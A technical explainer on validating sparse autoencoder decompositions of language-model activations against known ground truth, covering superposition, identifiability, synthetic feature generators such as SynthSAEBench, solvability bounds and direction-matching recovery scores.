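# Validating sparse decompositions of language model activations against known ground truth

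## What a sparse decomposition claims, and what counts as knowing the answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In GPT-2 Small, which researchers often use because it is small and public, this vector has 768 numbers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, and one of its basic tasks is to find out what information an activation carries, such as that the sentence is in French or that a quotation is still open. Sparse decomposition is a family of methods for this task that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large shared dictionary, where each direction is meant to stand for one thing the model represents.

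It is hard to judge whether a dictionary contains the right directions, because nobody has a list of the right ones for a real language model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that researchers use these methods precisely because they lack such a list. Researchers therefore also test the methods in cases where they know all or part of the answer. How much such a test can establish depends on which part they know.

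### Directions and superposition

The simplest guess would be that each neuron, meaning each single coordinate of the vector, carries one meaning. Often it does not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The linear representation hypothesis offers an alternative: the meaningful units are directions in the activation space, which may run across many neurons at once. An activation x is then approximately a weighted sum,

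x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each dᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ is the strength with which feature i is present on this token, and b is a constant offset. In the strong version that Makelov and colleagues state, one dictionary serves for all activations at a given place in the model, the strengths are never negative, and only a few of them differ from zero on any one input.

Researchers don't agree on how to state the hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) contrasts two versions. In the first, each feature is a one-dimensional direction. In the second, which is more mathematical, the representation of two features together is the sum of their representations, and scaling a feature scales its representation. The months of the year form an ordered circle in activation space, which some researchers have taken as evidence against the first version. The paper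 argues that such circles can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features whose occurrences are correlated. The dispute matters for validation because a test that plants one-dimensional directions assumes the first version.

A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, far fewer than the number of things a language model plausibly represents. It can hold vastly more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which causes some interference between features. For example, if two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 and the second feature is active with strength 5, measuring the activation along the first direction gives 0.5 even when the first feature is absent. These errors are tolerable as long as few features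 are active at once.

Sparsity also makes the decomposition possible. Finding thousands of strengths from 768 numbers means solving for more unknowns than equations, and without further restriction there are infinitely many solutions. Requiring nearly all the strengths to be zero can cut these down to one. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate it.

### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

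The usual approximation is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E, adds an offset c, and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU. Its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

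f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), x̂ = D f(x) + b.

The entries of f(x) are the firing strengths of the latents, the columns of D are their decoder directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)

on average over a large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of firing strength and so pushes most latents to zero; the constant λ sets how heavy the charge is. Nothing in this loss refers to meaning, or to what the model does with the activation afterwards. Much of the literature calls the latents "features" as well, which is unfortunate in the present context, since whether the latents match the features is what a validation has to find out.

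SAEs range from toy examples with four latents to networks with tens of millions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest had about 34 million latents. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

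The variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- L1, or ReLU, SAEs use the penalty above, which has the side effect of shrinking all firing strengths towards zero.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keep the k strongest latents on each activation, set the rest to zero, and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k strongest firings across a batch of n activations, so that some tokens get more than k latents and others fewer.
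- JumpReLU SAEs, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), give each latent a learned threshold below which it outputs zero, and penalise the number of active latents.
- Gated SAEs, from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, which counteracts the shrinkage.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must rebuild the activation on their own, so that general features tend to go to the early latents.
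- Matching Pursuit SAEs, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) motivates by the hierarchical structure of features, pick latents one at a time, each time the one that best fits what is still unexplained.

### Why low error does not identify the true dictionary

Suppose a model has only two dimensions to represent two colours and two shapes. Let red be the direction (1, 0) and green (−1, 0); let circle be (0, 1) and triangle (0, −1). Every input shows one coloured shape, and its colour and shape features both have strength 1. A red circle has the activation (1, 1), a green triangle has (−1, −1), and the activations for the four inputs are the corners of a square. The true dictionary has four directions and reconstructs each activation exactly with two active latents.

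Rotating the four arrows by 45 degrees makes each one point at a corner. The new dictionary also has four directions and zero reconstruction error, but it uses one active latent per point instead of two. Its latents stand for "red circle", "green triangle" and so on, and none of them stands for "red". The L1 penalty is lower for this dictionary, even though it is the wrong one. For a red circle, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 with the true directions and √2, about 1.41, with the rotated ones.

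Letting the strengths of colour and shape vary independently does not help. The activations then spread over the plane, and *any* rotation of the four arrows reconstructs each activation exactly with at most two active latents. Reconstruction error therefore cannot distinguish the true dictionary from the rotated ones, and the number of active latents hardly can either. If each strength is uniform between 0 and 1, the L1 penalty is still lower on average for the diagonal arrows, which represent the pairs, than for the true ones (about 0.94 versus 1).

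SAEs do learn the pairs. The research post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports an experiment with this arrangement, which a small network had learned when trained on two sets of two features. When the features' strengths were perfectly correlated, only one of five SAEs found any true features. When the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, across almost all the learning rates and penalty weights tried. Demian Till had argued shortly before, in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, that the L1 penalty should have this effect.

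If colours and shapes always appear together, the pairs are arguably as much the real units as the colours and shapes are. The post acknowledges this, so it also reports a version in which 75% of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. The SAEs found the true features more often in that version, but still not reliably. The two-by-two case is also special. With n colours and n shapes, there are 2n features but n² pairs, so each pair becomes rare when n is large. The post predicts that SAEs would then recover the individual colours and shapes.

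Larger dictionaries also have a degenerate case. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but it would reveal no structure. The gap between reconstruction and recovery remains at intermediate sizes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE architectures on synthetic data with 3,200 known features of unequal frequency. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

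*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition under which a sparse decomposition is unique. The condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2m, no activation has two different descriptions with m or fewer active directions. The example in the plane fails this condition even for m = 1, because red and green point in opposite directions and are therefore linearly dependent, so the spark is 2.

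That condition takes the dictionary as given. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a result about competing dictionaries. Suppose that at most K features are active at a time, that every set of K features occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths, and that no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out. Then any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly, with fewer directions, must use at least twice as many of them for some inputs. As an illustration, the paper describes a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, and then needs a second odd word to take the sidewalk away. Peng and colleagues observe that no method can separate two features that always occur together in the data.

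The theorem assumes that a true sparse dictionary exists, and shows only that no other equally economical dictionary describes the same activations. It does not prove that such features exist, as Peng and colleagues state, or that training will find them. Its assumptions concern the unknown features themselves, so a practitioner can more easily check whether independent training runs agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adopt this agreement as their working definition of identifiability, arguing that recovery of the true concepts is impossible to evaluate without access to them. They are surely right to treat agreement as a prerequisite for recovery, but it does not guarantee recovery, since repeated runs in the plane settled on the same wrong pairs.

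Nelson and colleagues also prove that fixing the dictionary does not always determine which latents fire. In the plane, if one dictionary contains all eight arrows, the true and the rotated, a red circle can be described exactly as either "red" plus "circle" or the single latent "red circle". Two encoders with identical directions could therefore differ in when they mark "red" as present. The choice of L0 is another source of error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that setting it too low makes an SAE mix correlated features, and that setting it too high leads to degenerate solutions that also mix them.

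Some differences between dictionaries are harmless. The order of the latents is arbitrary, since shuffling them leaves the sum unchanged. Scale is also arbitrary, since doubling a direction's length and halving its firing strengths leaves the reconstruction unchanged. But this rescaling would reduce the L1 penalty without increasing sparsity. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix the decoder directions at length one, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of its direction in the penalty. Reversing a direction is harmless only in SAEs that allow negative strengths, such as those of Nelson and colleagues. In an ordinary SAE it is an error, as the "red" and "green" example shows. A fair score must ignore order and scale but still reflect mixing, and the matching scores described later are meant to do this.

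### Four kinds of ground truth

Planted features give the most complete knowledge of the answer. An experimenter chooses a set of directions, uses a random rule to decide which of them are active and how strongly, and adds them up, so every direction and every activation is known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The paper defends the use of artificial data by calling the benchmark a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on the benchmark shows that a method works on this kind of data, but not how closely real activations resemble it.

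In a few places, a real model's architecture determines the true components of an activation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes how GPT-2 adds a learned vector for the token to another for its position in the sequence. Before the first layer, the activation is exactly this sum. The research note *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* lists every activation an SAE could receive there by adding each token vector to each position vector. However, the architecture does not determine how finely a dictionary should divide these components. The SAE in that note was trained on 128 positions but used only about 50 latents for position, most of which covered a range of neighbouring positions. Whether that counts as an error depends on the dictionary's purpose.

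Rules provide a third kind. When a model trains on the moves of a board game, the rules determine the state of the board after every move; in a formal language of nested brackets, they determine how many brackets are open. The researcher can compute these variables without error, but the rules don't determine whether the model encodes them, in what form, or along which directions. Bricken and colleagues recall that Li and colleagues found features in a model trained on Othello that did not appear to be stored as directions. Nanda later found another description of the same board under which they were.

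For ordinary text, researchers usually have only human labels. They may train a probe, a simple classifier, to read the labelled property from an activation or from a single latent. Gao and colleagues trained probes on single latents for 61 yes-or-no datasets, covering properties such as sentiment or the language of the text. Researchers can also average labelled prompts into reference directions to form a supervised dictionary, as Makelov and colleagues did. Both methods use categories chosen by people. Gao and colleagues say their probes rely on strong assumptions about which features are natural, and Makelov and colleagues warn that a dictionary may be useful without aligning with the chosen attributes. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a model might have no feature for "is the letter L", only separate features for the capital and lower-case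 letter. An SAE that correctly found both would still get an imperfect score.

### True of the input, represented, used

Reports on SAEs often conflate three claims. The first is that the input has a property. The second is that the model represents the property, meaning the activation carries that information in a form a specified reader can extract. The third is that the model uses the information, meaning the output would change if the information in the activation changed.

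A language model's activations can represent a fact about the input without that fact determining the output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines how language models count the occurrences of a letter in a word, a task they often get wrong. In all the models tested, probes could read the count from the activations with an accuracy above 80% at most layers. Even when a model went on to give a wrong answer, probes could still read the correct count at earlier layers.

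A successful probe is weaker evidence than it looks, even for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports Levinstein and Herrmann's concern that a probe may have learned a different property that correlates with the labelled one in the training data. It also notes that later layers cannot always use the information a probe can decode. Bricken and colleagues had a similar concern about dictionary learning. They chose SAEs over stronger iterative algorithms partly because those algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot read out.

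Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), removed a property from a model's representations, measured the change in behaviour, and concluded that probing accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random, since any damage may change the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because an effect shows that a component matters, but several accounts of what the component does may fit the same effect. Other parts of the network can also partly compensate for a disabled component, so a small effect does not prove that the component was unused.

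The four kinds of ground truth bear on these claims as follows.

| Ground truth | True of the input | Represented | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | There is usually no text; the record of firings takes its place | Guaranteed by construction | Usually does not arise, as no network reads the vectors |
| Sums fixed by the architecture | Known exactly | Guaranteed, at that layer | Needs an intervention |
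| Rule-defined states | Known exactly | Needs a probe or a similar test | Needs an intervention, whose correct result the rules predict |
| Human labels | Known as well as the labels are accurate | Needs a probe or a reference direction | Needs an intervention |

How to interpret a failure depends on the column on representation. Suppose that no latent of an SAE tracks a property that people have labelled in ordinary text. The SAE may have missed a feature. But the model may also not represent the property, or may represent it in pieces that the label lumps together, and in either case the result is not an error by the SAE. If a probe succeeds on the same activations, it is less likely that the model doesn't represent the property, but the model may still represent it in pieces. Planted features rule out both explanations, so a missing feature counts against the method.

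## Building synthetic activations with planted features

The usual method for planting features in artificial activations comes from the 2022 report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture. They built vectors from directions they had chosen, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the vectors, and checked whether the SAEs found the directions. Their code was proprietary, but the post *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* included a public version. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trace their own generator to an older idea, the Bernoulli-Gaussian model from the dictionary learning literature, in which a Bernoulli variable determines whether a component is present and a normally distributed variable determines its strength.

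### The recipe, with one sample worked by hand

The experimenter proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a direction of length one for each feature. Filling a vector with independent normal random numbers and dividing it by its length gives a direction that is equally likely to point anywhere. The directions stay the same for the whole data set.
2. For each activation, decide which features fire.
3. Draw a strength for each feature that fires, and set the other strengths to zero.
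4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results.
5. Add a bias, which is a constant vector, the same for every activation.

Take three features in two dimensions, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1). They should fire on 40%, 20% and 10% of activations. One way to arrange this is to draw a standard normal number for each feature and let the feature fire if the number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds that give the desired rates are 0.25, 0.84 and 1.28. Suppose the three draws are 0.9, 1.1 and −0.3. Features 1 and 2 then fire and feature 3 does not. Suppose further that strengths come from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and that the two draws are 1.5 and 2.5. The sum is

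1.5 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 2),

and with a bias of (0.5, −0.5) the finished activation is (3.5, 1.5).

The SAE receives only this last pair of numbers. The experimenter keeps the directions, the bias and the strengths (1.5, 2.5, 0) and later compares the SAE's latents with them. Some generators below apply further rules that switch features off after the first draw, and for these the experimenter has to record the final strengths.

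### Early generators

The Conjecture team used twice as many features as dimensions and drew feature strengths uniformly between 0 and 1. They expected some real features to be more common than others, so they made the firing probability fall exponentially from one feature to the next. They also expected some features to tend to occur together, so they drew a set of correlated normal numbers, converted each to a value between 0 and 1, and scaled each feature's firing probability by its value. They then used these scaled probabilities to decide separately whether each feature fired.

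Flipping a separate coin for each feature weakens the correlation considerably, even if the generator draws new values for every activation. If two features always share the same firing probability u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, they fire together only about a third more often than independent features would, because the average of u² is 1/3 and the square of the average of u is 1/4. Comparing the normal numbers directly with thresholds, as in the worked sample, avoids this, so two features with equal firing rates and perfectly correlated numbers always fire together.

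Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the recipe to 512 features in 256 dimensions and created correlations by dividing the features into 12 groups. Their description shows why a generator's output is worth checking. As written, the procedure picks 3 features from one randomly chosen group for each activation, but they report 36 active features, which would require picking 3 from every group. If only one group is active, features in the same group tend to fire together and features in different groups never do. If all groups are active, features in different groups fire independently, and a feature is less likely to fire when another in its group does. Counting the active features in a few thousand generated activations, and tabulating which ones fire together, would show which procedure the generator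 follows before any training.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso criticize synthetic tests of SAEs as small, unrealistic and different in every paper, and propose SynthSAEBench as a standard. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at a time. Each part of its design imitates a property that researchers believe real models have.

The feature directions are built to imitate superposition. They start out random, and 100 steps of optimisation then push them slightly apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure crowding by taking each direction's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other and averaging over all directions, which gives about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would be about equally crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with roughly 2,000 dimensions. SynthSAEBench can match that crowding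 with only 16,384 features because crowding depends far more on the number of dimensions D than on the number of features N. It grows roughly as √(ln N / D), although this formula underestimates the actual value, giving 0.11 for SynthSAEBench.

The firing rates follow a Zipfian distribution, a power law in which a few features are very common and most are rare. They fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a feature's rank, from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest. This imitates the frequencies of words and concepts in natural data. It also makes the test harder, since very common features dominate the reconstruction error and an SAE has fewer examples of the rare ones. Even the rarest feature, though, fires about 100,000 times in the benchmark's 200 million training activations.

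Each feature's firing strength has a mean between 4.0 and 5.0 and a standard deviation of around 0.5, which varies by feature. The resulting activations have an average length of 28, with a standard deviation of 5, which matches layer 10 of the small open language model Pythia-160M. Because these strengths are far from zero, firings are easier to detect than in the Conjecture data, where a feature could fire with a strength of 0.01 and be almost undetectable. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the spread of the strengths, all the SAEs became worse at detecting firings, presumably because weak firings are hard to distinguish from overlaps with other features.

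Concepts that occur together in text should fire together in the model, so the generator correlates the normally distributed numbers that it compares with the thresholds. A full table of correlations between 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. To avoid this, the generator computes each feature's number as a weighted sum of 25 random factors shared by all features, plus a random part unique to that feature. This requires only about 410,000 weights. With the benchmark's settings, the numbers for two randomly chosen features have a mild correlation, typically about 0.05, positive or negative.

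Most of the strong dependence between features comes from a hierarchy. A golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal, so a feature for the breed should fire only when the features for "dog" and "animal" do. The benchmark has 128 trees, each with four levels. Every feature above the bottom level has four children, which makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all. The other 5,504 features are outside the trees. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include the hierarchy because earlier work had linked it to absorption, a failure in which a specific latent takes over part of a general feature and the general latent stops firing on that part.

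These rules suppress many firings, so the generator compensates by drawing features at higher rates. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of activations and each of its four children should fire on 2%. If the generator drew each child at 2% and deleted it whenever the parent did not fire, the child would fire on only 0.2%. The generator therefore raises the rate to 2% / 10% = 20%. That is still too low, because the generator keeps only one sibling, chosen at random, when several are drawn. Each child has on average 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 competitors, so the generator multiplies the rate by 1.6, to 32%. After both rules, each child fires on about 1.97% of activations. The correction assumes that siblings are drawn independently. The correlations violate this assumption, which is another reason to measure the firing rates in the finished data.

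The bias is a random direction with length 0.5, which is small compared with the average activation length of 28. On one modern graphics processor, the generator produces about 300,000 activations per second, and training an SAE on 200 million of them takes 15 to 20 minutes. The benchmark's size is a compromise between scale and speed, because with a million features the generator would produce only 7,000 activations per second.

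### A plainer and more crowded design

Korznikov and colleagues use a much simpler generator, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and no hierarchy or bias. They chose 32 features per dimension because many earlier synthetic studies had used only about two, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 latents per dimension. Features fire independently, with 20 active on average, and their strengths follow a log-normal distribution with median 1, so they are always positive and occasionally large.

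The firing rates come in two versions. In one, every feature fires with probability 0.00625. In the other, the rates are heavy-tailed and spread evenly on a log scale, from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 316,000. Slightly more than half of the features in this version are rarer than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. Such rates require a very large evaluation set, since the rarest features will not occur even once in 100,000 activations.

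| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Average number active | 34 | 20 |
| Average similarity to the nearest other direction | 0.15 | about 0.36, by the same calculation |
| Firing rates | 0.4 to 0.0005, power law | all 0.00625, or 0.063 to 0.000003 |
| Dependence between features | shared factors, trees, exclusive siblings | none |
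| Bias | length 0.5 | none |
| SAE width | 4,096 | 3,200 |

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not independent, but they note that most of the SAEs they tested fail even in this simplified setting, and argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. Their argument about correlations is plausible. However, their design is harder than SynthSAEBench in at least one respect, since its directions overlap more than twice as much. The SAEs could be failing because of this overlap, which could be so severe that no method would succeed.

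### Checking that the task is solvable

The hand-worked sample already has this problem. Without its bias, the activation is (3, 2), which the generator made from features 1 and 2. But 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) is also (3, 2), so features 1 and 3 explain it equally well and with equally few features. Even someone who knew all three directions could not tell which pair had fired. The L1 penalty is lower for the true pair here, because its strengths add up to 4 and not 5, but minimizing the penalty would give the wrong pair whenever features 1 and 3 had produced the activation.

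Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers a rough guide to when such ambiguities disappear. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, apply it to SAEs. If at most k of N features are active, the number of dimensions has to exceed something proportional to

k ln(N/k).

There are very roughly (N/k)ᵏ ways to choose k features out of N, and k ln(N/k) is the logarithm of that number. The more combinations there are, the more measurements it takes to tell them apart.

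For SynthSAEBench, the formula gives 34 × ln(16,384/34), or about 210, which is well below the 768 dimensions available, so the task should be solvable. For the design of Korznikov and colleagues, it gives 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 101. That design has 100 dimensions, so its task is at the boundary of what is solvable.

The formula is only a rough guide. The theory leaves open a constant factor, and a factor of 2 would raise the two figures to about 420 and 203, in which case the second design would clearly have too few dimensions. The theory also assumes that the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means roughly that small groups of them behave almost as if they were perpendicular. Random directions usually satisfy it if there are enough dimensions. In addition, k should be the maximum number of active features, whereas 20 and 34 are averages. With 3,200 independent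 features, activations with 25 active features are common, and for those the formula gives 121. Finally, the formula assumes that any combination of features can occur, so it overstates the difficulty when a hierarchy rules out most combinations or when a few features account for most firings.

The formula also covers only part of an SAE's task. It assumes that the directions are known and addresses only whether an ideal algorithm could find the strengths, while an SAE has to learn the directions as well. This need not make success less likely, because an SAE can learn a direction from millions of activations, each of which may be ambiguous by itself. One of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained found nearly all the directions in the version with equal rates. This shows that an SAE can learn nearly all the directions in that version, which the formula could not show, but it leaves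 the question open for the heavy-tailed version.

An SAE's encoder is also weaker than an ideal algorithm. O'Neill and colleagues prove that the usual kind of encoder, which computes one weighted sum per latent and sets negative values to zero, cannot recover the strengths exactly for all sparse combinations when there are more features than dimensions. If it could, then whenever only one feature was active, the weighted sum for its latent would have to equal its strength, and the sums for all other latents would have to be zero or negative. Weighted sums add, so when features 1 and 2 are both active, the sum for latent 1 is the strength of feature 1 plus whatever feature 2 contributes. This is exact only if that contribution is zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so no feature may contribute to another feature's latent. That would require as many independent weighted sums as there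 are features, but there can be only as many as the activation has dimensions.

The theorem is about recovering exact strengths in every possible case, but most validations only check whether a latent fires when its feature does. A supervised probe can show how accurately an encoder could detect these firings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated two million activations and trained one logistic regression, a weighted sum with a threshold, for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true firings as labels. They tuned each feature's threshold separately and tested on held-out activations. The average F1 score was 0.974. An encoder of the usual kind could therefore detect these firings almost perfectly with the right weights, so the data can't explain a much lower score from an SAE.

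The probe is only a practical ceiling, since it covers just the most common quarter of the features and a nonlinear method might exceed it. It is also trained on labels that an SAE doesn't get, so a high score shows that the information is present in linear form but not that an unsupervised method can find it. To separate learning the dictionary from working out which features are active, O'Neill and colleagues run their own synthetic tests in three conditions. In the first they supply the true strengths and train only the encoder, in the second they supply the true directions and look only for the strengths, and in the third they supply neither. A method that fails only in the third condition has trouble learning the dictionary, while one that fails even with the true directions has trouble working out which features are active.

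They also draw strengths from a normal distribution centred on zero, so half of them are negative, and an ordinary ReLU latent can represent only the positive half. A fair test of ReLU SAEs should use positive strengths, as the other generators here do.

### Width, offsets and noise

The experimenter also decides how many latents the SAE has. Korznikov and colleagues give it exactly as many latents as there are features and set its L0 to the true average, so that nobody can blame a failure on badly chosen settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because they expect SAEs for language models always to have fewer latents than the unknown number of true features. Training rewards such a narrow SAE for mixing features, since one latent that covers parts of several features can reduce the error more than a latent devoted to one. They regard this mixing as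 the problem to be solved rather than a flaw in the test.

Both choices are reasonable, but they test different things. Equal width shows whether a method can find the dictionary under ideal conditions, which I expect most researchers will want to know first.

A narrower SAE tests the method under conditions that are probably closer to those in a language model. It can recover at most a quarter of the features, so its L0 should be lower than the true average of 34. The 12,288 features beyond the most common 4,096 each fire at a rate of at least 0.0005, so together they account for at least 6 of the 34. A perfect SAE for the most common 4,096 would therefore have an L0 of at most 28.

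Constant offsets are worth testing separately because in some models a few coordinates are large and nearly the same for every input. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Simon, Adams and Zou measure this offset with γ, the length of the average activation divided by the overall size of the variation around it. They find values below 1 for GPT-2, about 8 for a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, and about 15 for AlphaFold3. To study the offset's effect, they plant 100 features in 50 dimensions with exactly 5 active at a time, then add a constant of varying size to one coordinate.

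A large offset can disable latents before training starts. A latent's input is a weighted sum of the activation, with a constant part from the offset and a part that varies with the features. If the constant part is strongly negative, no activation can raise the sum above zero, and the latent never fires. Simon and colleagues derive the initial share of these dead latents as Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 activations. This gives practically none for γ = 1, about 30% for γ = 8 and 46% for γ = 40. Even more latents die in TopK SAEs, because those that point towards the offset fill all the top k places. Setting the SAE's bias to the centre of the data before training removes the problem. In their test at γ = 40, it raised recovery of the planted directions from poor to nearly complete.

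Experimenters validating decompositions for language models like GPT-2 can therefore keep the offset small, as SynthSAEBench does. They should still measure γ in the finished data, because positive feature strengths give the activations a non-zero average even without an added bias.

None of these generators adds random noise to the sum. Real activations may well contain a remainder that no sparse dictionary describes, and adding independent noise to every coordinate is a simple way to imitate it. In SynthSAEBench, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate would have a length of about 2.8, a tenth of the average activation's length, and would make up about 1% of the variance. Even the true dictionary with the true strengths could then explain only 99% of the variance, so an SAE's reconstruction should be judged against that figure. Even without added noise, the features for which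 a narrow SAE has no latents disturb it in much the same way.

### The objection that the features are linear by assumption

All these generators rely on the linear representation hypothesis. If some language model features are curved, or combine in ways other than addition, a method could pass every test of this kind and still fail on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this. They add that the real dependencies between features may be more complex than those they model, that there may be phenomena nobody has thought to include, and that they do not know the right settings for the number of features, the correlations or the hierarchy.

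SynthSAEBench replies with the lower-bound argument mentioned earlier, that linear features are the easiest case for an SAE. When SAEs disappoint on language models, a common explanation is that the models' features may not be exactly linear. That cannot explain the results on SynthSAEBench, where the features are linear by construction and no tested SAE recovers them perfectly. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the linearity hypothesis. The first half of this conclusion is convincing, but the second does not follow, because SAEs could have defects of their own and also face non-linear features in real models.

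The reply also covers only linearity, and synthetic data can be linear but still harder than real activations in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion features would have an average nearest similarity below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions, compared with 0.15 in their benchmark. A failure caused by crowding might therefore disappear in a large model. Researchers can test for this by varying the property in question and seeing whether the failure persists. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this for crowding by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. At 256 dimensions the guide value of 210 leaves little room, so the results at the upper end are more informative about large models.

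Researchers can also check how well synthetic activations resemble real ones by comparing how SAEs behave on each. The Conjecture team found clear differences when they moved from their artificial data to a small language model, and proposed changing the artificial data until the differences went away. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns familiar from language models, including that the SAEs with the best reconstruction don't have the best latents. This is evidence in the benchmark's favour, although data with a different structure might produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest building generators for rival hypotheses, such as that features form curved surfaces, and checking which generator makes SAEs train as they do on language models.

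## Scoring how well planted features were recovered

Recovery scores compare either the directions of an SAE's latents with the planted directions, or the latents' firings with the recorded firings. Both comparisons depend on which latent the experimenter pairs with which feature.

### Matching directions

Suppose we train an SAE with three latents on data with three features, and its decoder directions have the following cosine similarities with the true directions.

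| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Latent B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Latent C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Latents A and B have both learned feature 1, latent C has learned feature 3, and no latent has learned feature 2.

The latent-side score takes the highest cosine in each row and averages over the L latents. If wⱼ is the direction of latent j and dᵢ that of feature i, both of length one, it is

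(1/L) Σⱼ maxᵢ (wⱼ · dᵢ) = (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.90.

This number is high because every latent resembles some feature. The absence of feature 2 does not lower it, and an SAE made of a thousand copies of one correct latent would score a perfect 1.

The feature-side score takes the highest cosine in each column and averages over the N features:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ (wⱼ · dᵢ) = (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.67.

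Korznikov and colleagues use this side, as the Conjecture team did before them. They report the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.8, which is two out of three here. The feature side exposes missing features but doesn't penalize useless latents, since adding latents can't lower a column's maximum. It can also count one latent toward two features. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features, like "red circle" in the earlier example, has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so both features appear partly recovered although neither has its own latent.

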